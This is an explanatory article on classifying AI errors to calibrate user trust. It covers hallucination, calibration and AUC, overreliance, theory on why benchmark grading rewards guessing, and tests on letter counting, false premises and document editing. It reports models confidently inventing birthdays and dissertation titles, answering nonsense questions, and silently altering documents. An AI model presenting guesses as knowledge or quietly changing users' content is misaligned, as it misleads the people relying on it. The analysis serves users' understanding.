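# Sorting AI errors into known limitations and broken confidence signals: what users need to know to calibrate trust

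## What it means to sort an AI error

Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, generate text in reply to questions or instructions. People use them to look up facts, write code and get advice, and some of the answers are wrong. When a model presents a false statement as fact, researchers call the statement a hallucination. Hallucinations have become less common, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for a scientific assessment that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. But Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) report in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that leading models without search tools still hallucinate on plain factual questions. Users therefore have to decide which answers to accept, usually without knowing the truth in advance. Sorting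 errors by what could have alerted the user helps with that decision.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author and a researcher at OpenAI. The prompt asked for a date only if the model knew it. Over three attempts, the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

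A person's birthday can't be inferred from their name, and few texts mention the birthday of a computer scientist, so the model had little to learn the date from. A user who knew that language models are unreliable on such facts would have known from the task alone to doubt the date.

The answer gave no sign that it might be wrong. It was an exact date in the requested format, and because the prompt asked for a date only if it was known, giving one looked like a claim to know it. A user who asked only once would have had no reason, from the answer alone, to think it was a guess.

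A known limitation is a kind of task on which tests or incidents show that models of a given type often err, so users can expect errors before reading the answer. The birthday question is one such task. A broken confidence signal is a feature of an answer that readers take as a sign of reliability but that doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. The exact date in the birthday answer is an example. An error can involve both, as the birthday error does, because the first term describes the task and the second describes the answer. Both are working labels, not established terms in the research literature.

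### Four combinations

Crossing the two questions gives four situations, and each asks something different of the user.

| | The answer shows doubt | The answer looks reliable |
|---|---|---|
| **Errors are foreseeable from the task** | Expect the error; the hedge confirms the suspicion | Learn the failure mode, since the answer gives no help |
| **The task looks ordinary** | Heed the hedge | Check outside the model, since nothing warned |

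Suppose DeepSeek-V3 had replied "possibly in June, but I am not sure". The date would still be wrong, but a user would have to ignore two warnings to be misled by it. Yona and colleagues use "hallucination" only for confident errors, meaning wrong information given without appropriate qualification, so they would not count this reply as one. They treat a hedged error as a hypothesis for the user to consider.

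A hedge matters more when the question itself gives the user no reason to doubt the answer. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) used a textbook physics question about what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together. In one version, the model's explanation opened with a statement that it was not completely sure of its answer, velocity, which was correct. The researchers had instructed the model to sound unsure, so the example doesn't show how models hedge without such instructions. It does show that a user who heeds a hedge has to look the answer up, and will sometimes find that it was right.

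The actual birthday error belongs in the top right of the table, where only knowledge of the failure mode protects the user. In a more elaborate case, Kalai and colleagues asked three models for the title of Kalai's dissertation, with no web search. One placed it at Carnegie Mellon in 2002, another at Harvard in 2005 and the third at MIT in 2007, each with a plausible title. All the titles and years were wrong. Such answers are more persuasive than a bare date because they look like library records, but they are no more accurate.

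Users cannot work out a model's known limitations from their own sense of what is hard. Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news report on the same international assessment, notes that models which excel in complex contexts can fail at simple tasks such as counting objects. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and it returned 2 or 3, when the correct answer is 1. A person who could do advanced mathematics but couldn't count the letters in a word would be very unusual, so experience with people is a poor guide to which tasks a model will fail.

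The remaining errors come without any warning. In early 2026, a Mastodon user told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked whether to walk or drive. All four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) repeated the question with a distance of 100 metres. Without added instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended driving in none of 20 trials. Some of the wrong answers in the study included supporting arguments, such as that walking saves fuel. Because the question is ordinary and the answers sound sensible, the user has to check them independently of the model, in this case by thinking about where the car is. When Jo followed up with "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?", the model corrected itself in 95% of cases, but only a user who had already noticed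 the error would ask that.

Errors can move between these situations. After the car wash question drew hundreds of comments on the forum Hacker News, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 similar items for *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*. Each item includes numbers that suggest a calculation, but the task, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, is impossible for a physical or practical reason. The best of 12 models identified the problem and declined to go along with it on 54.8% of the items, and eight models did so on less than 30%. The researchers kept the items that made a model fail, so these figures do not estimate how often such errors happen in ordinary use. But they document a once surprising weakness that users could now learn about. Warnings also become outdated when a new model no longer makes an old mistake. Whether a limitation counts as known therefore depends on the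 model and the date.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for each token that could come next given the text so far, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft research review by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, notes that the same prompt can lead to different outputs because the selection usually involves chance. The probabilities come from two stages of training. In pretraining, developers fit the model to a very large body of text, and in post-training they refine it, often to reduce hallucinations. Because each new token depends on the ones before it, a reply that starts with "walk" is likely to continue with reasons for walking, and listing those reasons is no evidence that they were considered beforehand.

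An AI model's "confidence" can mean two things. Researchers can calculate its internal confidence from token probabilities. For multiple-choice questions, Steyvers and colleagues used the probability of the chosen letter relative to the other letters. For short answers, they asked the model whether its own answer was true or false and used the probability of "true". Chatbot users don't normally see these numbers. They see the model's stated confidence, such as "I am sure" or "about 80%", which is generated text like the rest of the reply and may not match the internal figure.

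An answer that didn't warn the user may still have been able to. The model gave three different dates in three attempts at the birthday question, which suggests that its probabilities were spread over many dates, so it could have hedged honestly. Yona and colleagues use the term "faithful uncertainty" for wording that matches how likely the model is to give a conflicting answer if asked again. By this standard, a model that never recommends driving to the car wash in 20 trials has very little uncertainty to report. They call confident wrong answers "honest mistakes", though they write about factual questions and leave reasoning errors aside. Better hedging would not flag such errors, so for some of them the user will stay in the bottom right of the table.

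### Calibration and discrimination

If a model states its confidence as a number, the user needs to know how much to trust that number. This depends on two properties that are easy to confuse.

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy: of the answers given 80% confidence, 80% are right. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) traces the notion to a 1982 paper by Dawid, whose example was a weather forecaster. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days for which she announces a 30% chance of rain. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, which Steyvers and colleagues write as

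$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{conf}(B_m) - \mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Expected calibration error is computed by sorting all N answers into M bins by confidence, such as 50–60% and 60–70%. For each bin B<sub>m</sub>, conf is the average confidence and acc is the share of answers that are right. The error is the average absolute gap between conf and acc, with each bin weighted by its number of answers, |B<sub>m</sub>|. For example, if a model gives 50 answers at 90% confidence and 35 are right, its accuracy is 70% and the gap is 20 points. If it gives another 50 answers at 60% confidence and 30 are right, the gap is zero. The error is then 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10, where a perfect score is zero. Because the formula ignores the sign of each gap, the result doesn't show whether the model is overconfident or underconfident.

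Discrimination is the degree to which right answers receive higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC, or AUROC in some papers), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{N_{\mathrm{right}} \times N_{\mathrm{wrong}}} \sum_{i=1}^{N_{\mathrm{right}}} \sum_{j=1}^{N_{\mathrm{wrong}}} s(C_i, C_j)$$

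N<sub>right</sub> and N<sub>wrong</sub> are the numbers of right and wrong answers, C<sub>i</sub> is the confidence of a right answer and C<sub>j</sub> that of a wrong one. The score s is 1 if C<sub>i</sub> is higher, 0 if it is lower and ½ if the two are equal. Steyvers and colleagues print a version that gives ties no points, but half a point is the common convention, and the difference matters in the example below. An AUC of 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 means confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

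A model that answers 100 questions with 80% confidence each time and gets 80 right is perfectly calibrated. All the answers fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 80%, so the calibration error is zero. But all 80 × 20 = 1,600 pairs of a right and a wrong answer are tied in confidence, so the AUC is 0.5. The confidence score can't help a user find the 20 errors, and checking 20 answers at random would turn up about four of them. Yona and colleagues make the same point with a constant confidence of 60%, and they add that a model that hedges every answer alike gives no signal either.

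A model can also be badly calibrated yet separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly. Suppose it assigned 65% confidence to each of the 80 right answers and 55% to each of the 20 wrong ones. Its calibration error would be 0.39, because all the answers given 65% were right and all those given 55% were wrong. Its AUC would be 1, and a user who noticed the pattern could find every error. For someone deciding which answers to accept, this model is more useful than the perfectly calibrated one.

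Models in practice fall between these extremes, and a model with middling discrimination has to withhold many right answers to avoid most of its errors. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25% and an AUC of 0.71. Cutting its error rate to 5% by withholding low-confidence answers would also mean withholding 52% of its right answers.

### Accepting and rejecting answers

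People's reliance on an AI's answer doesn't always match their trust in it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as observable behaviour. A programmer who distrusts a model may still paste in its code to meet a deadline. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists saving time among the things besides trust that influence reliance.

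Overreliance means accepting wrong answers, and it is measured as the share of wrong answers that the user accepts. Underreliance means rejecting right answers, and it is measured as the share of right answers that the user rejects. Ibrahim and colleagues connect the two to the "misuse" and "disuse" of automation in Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 typology. Researchers give underreliance less attention, although *The Decision to Verify* (2026) argues that it can do as much harm as overreliance. Reliance is calibrated when both shares are low.

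An invented example shows why both shares are necessary. A model gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong. A user reviews them, receives a general warning that AI makes mistakes, and then reviews a similar batch.

| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, of 80 | 76 | 60 |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 20 | 15 | 11 |
| Overreliance | 75% | 55% |
| Underreliance | 5% | 25% |
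| Answers misjudged | 4 + 15 = 19 | 20 + 11 = 31 |

After the warning, the user misjudges 31 of the 100 answers, up from 19. Accepting every answer without reading it would have produced only 20 misjudgements. The warning would still look like a success to someone who looked only at overreliance or who compared acceptance with accuracy. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) mentions, as one of several possible criteria, that reliance may be excessive when users accept a larger share of suggestions than the system gets right. The user accepted 91 answers from a model with 80% accuracy before the warning and 71 after it, so reliance is no longer excessive by that criterion.

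The warning lowered acceptance of right answers from 95% to 75% and of wrong answers from 75% to 55%, a drop of 20 points in each case. The user became more suspicious of every answer but no better at telling right from wrong, so their trust was lower without being better calibrated. Since right answers outnumber wrong ones four to one, the warned user accepts four fewer wrong answers and rejects 16 more right ones out of every 100 answers. The warning is still worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as rejecting a right one, which is plausible for drug doses but implausible for film recommendations.

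Studies complicate this sorting. Passi and colleagues point out that a model's output can be partly right, and they distinguish two ways of judging reliance. Reliance can be outcome-graded, based on whether the accepted answer turned out right, or strategy-graded, based on whether accepting it was reasonable given how well the model usually does on such a task. If a person is right 60% of the time and a system 99.999% of the time, it is reasonable for an unsure person to follow the system, even on the rare occasion when it errs. Users need to know a model's limitations to make the strategy-graded judgement. To catch the single bad answer on a task where the model is usually good, they need a working confidence signal or an outside check.

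Raees and Papangelis also note that a user who accepts a right answer may have known it already, so accepting it doesn't necessarily show skill in judging the model. Many experiments therefore record the user's own answer first and count only the cases where the model disagrees and one of the two is right. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, did this with 46 physicians and a model that cited sources. When the physician was right and the model wrong, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support the model, but in 8 of 23 if one did.

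## Theory: why language models guess instead of saying they do not know

DeepSeek-V3 could have declined to give Adam Kalai's birthday, but it guessed. Kalai and colleagues explain the guess in two parts. The first is a theorem about base models, which have only gone through pretraining. It shows that pretraining leads a model to produce false statements even if every sentence in its training text is true. The second is an argument about incentives. The tests that developers use to compare models reward guessing over admitting ignorance.

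### Judging statements and generating them

The theorem relies on a test in which a program labels statements as valid or wrong. Half of the statements come from the training text, which the theorem assumes to be free of errors, and half are plausible errors picked at random. The program uses the probability that a language model assigns to each statement. It labels a statement valid if the model would generate it with a probability above a cut-off, and wrong otherwise. With a well-trained model that never generated errors, most of these labels would be correct. So if a well-trained model's probabilities can't separate valid statements from errors, the model must generate errors. In this sense, generating only valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them.

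Kalai and colleagues express this as a lower bound on the error rate:

$$\mathrm{err} \;\geq\; 2\cdot \mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

Here err is the probability that the base model generates an error, and err<sub>iiv</sub> is the share of statements that the program mislabels ("iiv" stands for "Is it valid?"). |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| is the number of plausible errors, and the cut-off is 1/|E|. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability that the model gives to statements above the cut-off and their total probability in the training text.

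Birthdays that never appear in the training text illustrate the bound. Each person has one valid date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| and the cut-off are both 1/364. A model with no information about a birthday gives each date a probability of 1/365. That is below the cut-off, so the program labels every date as an error. It therefore misclassifies the valid half of the test, which makes err<sub>iiv</sub> 0.5. No date is above the cut-off, so δ is zero. The bound is then 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or about 99.7%, which is close to the actual error rate of a random guess, 364/365.

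The proof considers the program's two possible mistakes separately. If the program accepts an error, the model generates that error with a probability above 1/|E|, while the error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test. The model's error rate is therefore at least twice the share of the test that the program gets wrong by accepting errors. If the program rejects valid statements, a calibrated model must give everything below the cut-off about the same total probability as those statements have in the training text. Valid statements below the cut-off can account for only a little of that total, at most |V|/|E|, because each gets no more than 1/|E|, and the rest goes to errors.

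The bound is informative only if δ is usually small, and pretraining tends to keep it small because it penalises a model for giving low probability to text that people wrote. If the statements above the cut-off had too little probability in total, scaling up their probabilities would reduce the penalty, so training would move the model in that direction. Measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions fit this account, since the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after post-training.

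The proof traces errors to the difficulty of telling valid statements from invalid ones. It applies whatever the model's architecture, and whether or not the model produces one word at a time. Spelling follows patterns, so models rarely misspell words. Counting letters also follows a rule, but DeepSeek-V3 was poorly suited to it, partly because it receives DEEPSEEK as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly. A better model can remove that limitation, but no model can work out an arbitrary date that its training text doesn't contain.

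### Facts that appear once

Turning this into an error rate for a whole class of facts requires knowing how many are missing from the training text. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate this from the text itself. The chance that the next item from a source will be new is roughly the share of items seen so far that occurred exactly once. So if many facts appear only once in a sample, many others are probably missing from it.

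Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. About one in five further statements from the same source would then concern someone whose birthday the model has never seen. Kalai and colleagues prove that, with at least 99% probability, a base model's error rate on such arbitrary facts satisfies

$$\mathrm{err} \;\geq\; \mathrm{sr} \;-\; \frac{2}{|E|} \;-\; \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} \;-\; \delta$$

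where sr is the share of training statements whose fact appears once, |E| is the number of wrong answers per question, and N is the number of training statements. With sr = 0.20, |E| = 364 and N = 100 million, the two middle terms are about 0.005 and 0.015. A perfectly calibrated model would therefore get at least 18% of birthday questions wrong, if people asked about each person as often as the training text mentions them. The once-seen facts aren't necessarily the ones it gets wrong, since it may have memorised those. They indicate how many facts it never saw.

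Users can therefore treat obscure facts as a known limitation. Models rarely get Einstein's birthday wrong, which appears in many texts. They are much less reliable on a private person's birthday, the title of a little-known dissertation or a detail from the minutes of a public meeting.

The bound applies less clearly to references. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, which proved an earlier version of it, points out that even an uncited article usually appears on its author's CV, on institutional pages and in several indexes. Few references are one-off facts, so the theorem doesn't imply that a model must get them wrong. Models still invent references, possibly because their limited parameters must also store so much other information. The advice to check references is sound, but it is based more on experience with models than on this bound.

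### Facts missing from the training data

Calibration may force errors, but Das and Srivastava (2026) show in *Innovation* that, under certain assumptions, giving it up isn't enough to avoid them. The key factor in their analysis is how often a model generates statements that aren't in its training data, which they call innovation.

The theory assumes that the model generates text without a prompt, that its training data contain no errors, that true statements are rare among all possible statements, and that every statement outside the training data is equally likely to be true. A new statement is then almost always false because nothing distinguishes the few true ones, so the model can reliably avoid false statements only by repeating its training data. If there are at least 1,000 unseen statements for every true one, then with 95% probability at least 98% of the model's new output is false,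 whether or not the model is calibrated.

Das and Srivastava also derive a bound from the share of facts that the training data lack. At 95% probability it reads

$$h \;\geq\; \frac{m}{K+1} \;-\; \frac{20}{|U|} \;-\; \mathrm{Mis}$$

where h is the hallucination rate and m is the chance that the next statement from the source is missing from the training data. K is the largest possible number of true statements, |U| is the number of possible statements outside the training data, and Mis is the model's miscalibration. An earlier bound under the same assumptions became empty as the training data grew, which left open the hope that enough data would end hallucination. The new bound doesn't have that weakness, but dividing by K + 1 makes it very small. With 20% of facts missing and a million true statements, the first term is one in five million. A second version holds with higher probability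 and divides by (K + 1)², so it is smaller still. These bounds show that errors persist, not that they are common.

The assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true is reasonable for birthdays but not for arithmetic, because a model that has learned to add can produce correct sums that its training text never contained. Das and Srivastava used 2,350 customer reviews to test their idea on n-gram models, which pick each word based on the few words before it. The share of hallucinated sentences closely followed the share of new sentences. But the judges only decided whether each sentence could be a review, so the experiment provides little evidence about factual accuracy or modern chatbots.

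### How grading rewards guesses

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" when it lacks a fact, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the field's main tests discourage this. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average if it guesses and 0 if it abstains. Even a random guess at a birthday scores slightly more on average than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined grade this way. In the tenth, a language model scores answers from 1 to 10, and "I don't know" may still score lower than a passable answer that contains a falsehood.

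They propose subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and stating the confidence threshold t in the question's instructions. If p is the chance of being right, the expected score of an answer is

$$p - (1-p)\cdot\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if p is greater than t. At a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. Kalai and colleagues print 2 here, but that must be a slip, because a penalty of 2 would make guessing worthwhile from 67%.

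| Chance of being right | Average score, right-or-wrong grading | Average score, 3-point penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.20 − 2.40 = −2.20 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.60 − 1.20 = −0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.75 − 0.75 = 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 |

"I don't know" scores 0 under both rules, so with the penalty a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

The scoring rule can change which model looks better. In a summary for OpenAI, Kalai and colleagues compare two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on the other 52%. On accuracy alone, o4-mini is ahead. With a 3-point penalty for each wrong answer, o4-mini would average −2.01 points per question and gpt-5-thinking-mini −0.56. Both would score worse than a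 model that never answered, although they might have answered differently if they had been told about the penalty.

Some exams, including India's JEE and the American AMC mathematics contests, have long used such penalties or given partial credit for blank answers. Kalai and colleagues want the established tests to adopt them, because adding a few separate hallucination tests would have little effect while many others still reward guessing. They want the threshold stated because otherwise no single model is best, since the higher the hidden penalty, the more often a model should decline to answer.

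This argument shows which behaviour earns the highest score, but not how much of the guessing in today's models comes from grading. The 2025 paper reports no experiment that trains the same model under both rules. The remedy also requires a model to have a usable estimate of its own accuracy and compare it with the threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) found little sign of this in small open models. Offering the reply "I abstain" raised abstention sharply, but raising the threshold from 50% to 90% barely changed it. Moon also reports that in a 2026 version of Kalai and colleagues' paper, four leading models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at 75% and 90% they scored below a model that always abstains.

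### Whether a model has to hallucinate

The theorem about base models doesn't make hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated by the theorem's standard because it abstains far more often than people do in the training text. The bound allows for training text in which people sometimes write "I don't know", but a calibrated base model would write it only about as often as they do. Post-training can make a model say it more often, which leaves more questions unanswered.

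Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, nevertheless claim to prove that hallucination is inevitable. One of their proofs uses the halting problem, which asks whether a given computer program will eventually stop. No algorithm can answer this correctly in every case, so they conclude that every model errs on infinitely many such questions. But the proof allows the model only two outputs, "stops" and "doesn't stop". It is convincing under that restriction but doesn't apply to a model that may also say it can't tell.

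Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, object that a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, can't tell when to abstain. They argue that it continues patterns in text and has no internal sign of whether it knows something. They conclude that better grading may reduce hallucinations but can't remove the cause. As evidence, they cite their own earlier experiments, in which an external program checked claims against a structured set of facts and blocked every false answer.

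Their objection only partly applies, since Kalai and colleagues trace the origin of hallucinations to the statistics of pretraining and blame grading only for their persistence. The experiments show that an outside check can work where a reliable set of facts exists, but they don't prove that nothing inside a model could help. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), which examined when models abstain on multiple-choice questions, offers evidence of an internal signal. According to Moon's summary, confidence predicted abstention and, in one model, helped cause it. The signal can be useful without amounting to knowledge in a human sense, as long as it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

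A more serious gap in the theory is that, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes, an incorrect response doesn't have to come from random guessing. On a question like the car wash one, where the model has almost no doubt, a penalty would give it little reason to abstain. Search tools supply missing facts, but right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing. The theory also simplifies what counts as an error. It treats a biography with one wrong date the same as one that is wrong throughout, and its definition doesn't cover a reply that misreads an ambiguous question.

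None of these results gives the error rate of a particular product. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) notes that simple statistics of the training data can yield an estimate if the model is well calibrated. But Das and Srivastava point out that companies rarely release those data. Post-training also changes the calibration, and users ask about different things from those most common in training text. The theory explains even less about how users react, because it counts an error the same whether or not anyone believes it.

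## Tests of models: tasks on which errors can be expected

Models are known to make errors on obscure facts, and the theory of pretraining explains why. Tests have found other limitations that depend less on how often a fact appears in training data than on how a model receives text or treats a user's assumptions. A user can recognise six of these limitations from the question alone.

### Letters, counts and long calculations

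Before text reaches a language model, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens and replaces each one with an ID number. The cuts differ between companies. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) gives the example of "antidisestablishmentarianism", which becomes nine tokens for Claude and five for Gemini or Grok. An ID number carries no information about spelling, so the model has to learn from its training text which letters each token contains. To count the Ts in a long word, it must recall the spelling of each token and add up the Ts.

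*CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) is a test of this skill built from 175,000 strings of 4 to 10 characters. Seven models answered four kinds of question, and only exact answers counted as right.

| Question about a word | Average of seven models | GPT-4o, the best of them |
|---|---|---|
| How often does this letter appear? | 77% | 89% |
| How many different characters are there? | 48% | 66% |
| Where does this letter first appear? | 44% | 65% |
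| Where does this letter last appear? | 32% | 63% |

The popular question about the number of Rs in "strawberry" is of the first kind, which turned out to be the easiest.

Tokens explain only part of these errors. On the counting questions, accuracy depended more on the word's length and the size of the right answer than on how the tokeniser had split the word. On the position questions, models did worse when the letter was inside a long token, which fits the idea that a token hides the order of its letters, but the correlation was weak (about −0.25 for GPT-4o).

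All seven models date from 2024 or earlier, so these scores don't show how often current models fail. The 2026 international assessment still lists counting objects among the simple tasks that strong models fail at.

Long calculations are difficult because numbers also reach the model as tokens, often several digits at a time, and because the model has to keep track of intermediate results in the text it generates. Writing out the steps helps, as it helped DeepSeek-R1 to count letters, but an error in any step can make the final answer wrong.

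Code removes most of this problem, since a one-line program counts letters or multiplies large numbers exactly. Uzan and Pinter mention code as a remedy but didn't test it. Code helps only if the model runs it, and a chatbot may answer directly when a question looks trivial. Users should be wary whenever they ask for an exact figure that a person would get by counting or working on paper. They can ask the model to run code and then check that it did.

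### Facts the model never received

Developers stop collecting training text at some date, known as the training cut-off. A model has information about later events only if a search tool or the user provides it. The same is true of private information, such as an email that the user mentions but doesn't paste into the conversation.

Errors about outdated facts can be harder to notice than errors about obscure ones. Asking DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday a second time would have exposed the guess. But if a minister left office after the training cut-off, asking again who holds the post wouldn't expose the error. The training text consistently supports the old name, so the model would probably give that name every time, with good reason to be confident.

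Models can use web search to find published facts they lack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for a model released in September 2026, reports that the model got 91.5% right on BrowseComp, a test that asks for facts which are hard to find on the web. Its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol got 90.4% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 got 90.8%. These figures are OpenAI's own and don't separate recent facts from older ones. The test also makes clear that search is needed. In ordinary use, a model may have no sign that its information is out of date and may answer from memory.

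Search can't supply a private document, and models don't reliably decline to answer when they lack the information they need. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which models had to say whether a text's sentiment was positive or negative. Models sometimes still answered after researchers had removed every word that expressed a sentiment.

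Warning signs include words such as "current", "latest" and "this year", and topics that change, such as prices, laws, office-holders and software versions. A reference to something outside the conversation, such as "my contract", is also a warning sign. Users can check whether an answer about a recent fact links to a dated source, but if the fact is private, they have to provide the document.

### Missing information and false premises

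Some questions have no good answer, either because they leave out something essential or because they assume something false. *When Confidence Fails* tests models on the first kind. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) took 500 multiple-choice questions from a collection based on Indian medical entrance exams and replaced the right option in each with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer".

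GPT-5 chose the new option in only 19.2% of cases and gave a wrong answer in the rest, while the older GPT-4o chose it in 38.2%. GPT-5 was thus worse at declining to answer, although it had been more accurate on the original medical questions (82.8% against 78.4%).

The study is less informative about missing clinical information than its title suggests. The researchers changed the list of options but not the patient's case, so a model could have had enough information to find the right answer even though it wasn't listed. "None of these" would have been accurate, but the test didn't offer it. The results show that models often pick a wrong option when no right one is available, but not how often they overlook a gap in a patient's history.

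Tahermazandarani and colleagues suggest that models are biased toward answering because most of their training questions have answers. This explanation is plausible and consistent with the argument about grading, but their experiment doesn't test it.

Peter Gostev's BullshitBench v2 tests how models respond to false premises, using 100 questions that combine real terms from software, finance, law, medicine and physics in ways that make no sense. Three models grade each reply as clear pushback, partial recognition or acceptance. Arena, a website that compares models, reports clear pushback rates from 2% to 91% across 88 model configurations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate. The rate was 78% for the open model Qwen 3.5, 48% for GPT-5.4 and 13% for DeepSeek V3.2.

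The three graders agreed on about 80% of replies, so small differences between models mean little. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the graders, which may have raised its score slightly. But the other two graders came from OpenAI and Google, and the final score averages all three.

Longer reasoning didn't reliably help, and in several model families it reduced the pushback rate. Arena tentatively suggests that reasoning training teaches a model to solve whatever problem it receives, so it uses the extra reasoning to construct an answer. Search may not help much either, because every term in these questions is real and a search would find pages about each one.

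These questions are artificial, but people also ask false-premise questions by accident. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) used questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. About a quarter of the questions in that collection assume something false. On a sample of 500 sound and 500 false-premise questions, the models answered both kinds equally fluently. Asking them outright whether the premise was sound helped little, as their replies separated the two kinds with an AUC between 0.43 and 0.67, where 0.5 is chance. One of the models was Qwen2.5-7B, which is small and fairly old, so current leading models may do better.

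A question that begins "Why does" or "Since" often contains a claim that the user hasn't checked. The safest approach is to look up that claim separately before asking for an explanation. Users can spot missing information more easily by thinking about what a professional would ask first. For example, a pharmacist would want a child's weight before suggesting a dose, so if a model gives a dose without it, that dose is based on an assumption.

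### Long documents and long conversations

When a model edits a document without tools, it regenerates the whole text token by token. This can introduce errors into lines the user didn't want to change, and the next edit starts from the damaged version.

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured damage to documents by using edits that can be undone. In one example, a model splits an organisation's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one in date order. A perfect model would end up with the original document. The researchers used real documents from 52 fields, ran ten of these round trips in a row and compared the result with the original. Each field had its own scoring program. The recipe program gives 40% of the score to ingredients, 40% to steps and 20% to tips.

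After 20 edits, Gemini 3.1 Pro had preserved 80.9% of the content, Claude 4.6 Opus 73.1% and GPT 5.4 71.5%. About 80% of the loss came from round trips that each lowered the score by at least ten points, while in other round trips the model returned the document almost intact. GPT 5.4 still scored 94.3% after the first two edits, so someone who checked only the early edits would have overestimated how well it preserved the document.

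Weaker models mostly lost content, which a user might notice because the document gets shorter. The leading models mostly altered content, which can be harder to notice. For example, a recipe that lists 800 grams of butter instead of 200 looks as complete as the original.

Longer documents lost more content. Over 20 edits, GPT 5.4 preserved 91.4% of the content in documents of about 1,000 tokens, but only 59.9% in documents of 10,000 tokens. Results also depended on the type of document. Of the 19 models, 17 edited Python code without loss, but the best model reached 98% in only 11 of the 52 fields. Good results with code are therefore a poor reason to trust a model with sheet music or an earnings statement.

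All four GPT models that Laban and colleagues tested with basic tools for reading files, writing files and running code did worse than they had without them. GPT 5.4 dropped from 71.5% to 68.3%. The models often rewrote files directly when they could have used code, which a better-designed system might have prevented. The simulation also had no user who corrected errors between edits, so it overstates the damage for people who check as they go.

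Finding information in a long text is a different task, and models have become much better at it. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on a test of retrieving one of eight similar passages from a text of 512,000 to a million tokens, compared with 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A user of the newer model therefore has less reason to worry that it will miss a passage. But a model that finds every passage can still damage the document when rewriting it, and OpenAI's page includes no results for rewriting.

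Long conversations add a source of error because the model's earlier replies become part of the text it continues. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), average performance fell from 90% to 65% when the same instructions were spread over several messages instead of given all at once. Models tended to make a mistake early and not recover from it.

*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li et al., 2026) repeated the comparison with five models, including the recent GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. It used 627 instructions for tasks such as writing code, solving maths problems and summarising. The loss depended strongly on the task and the model, and the models that did best with complete instructions didn't necessarily handle scattered ones best.

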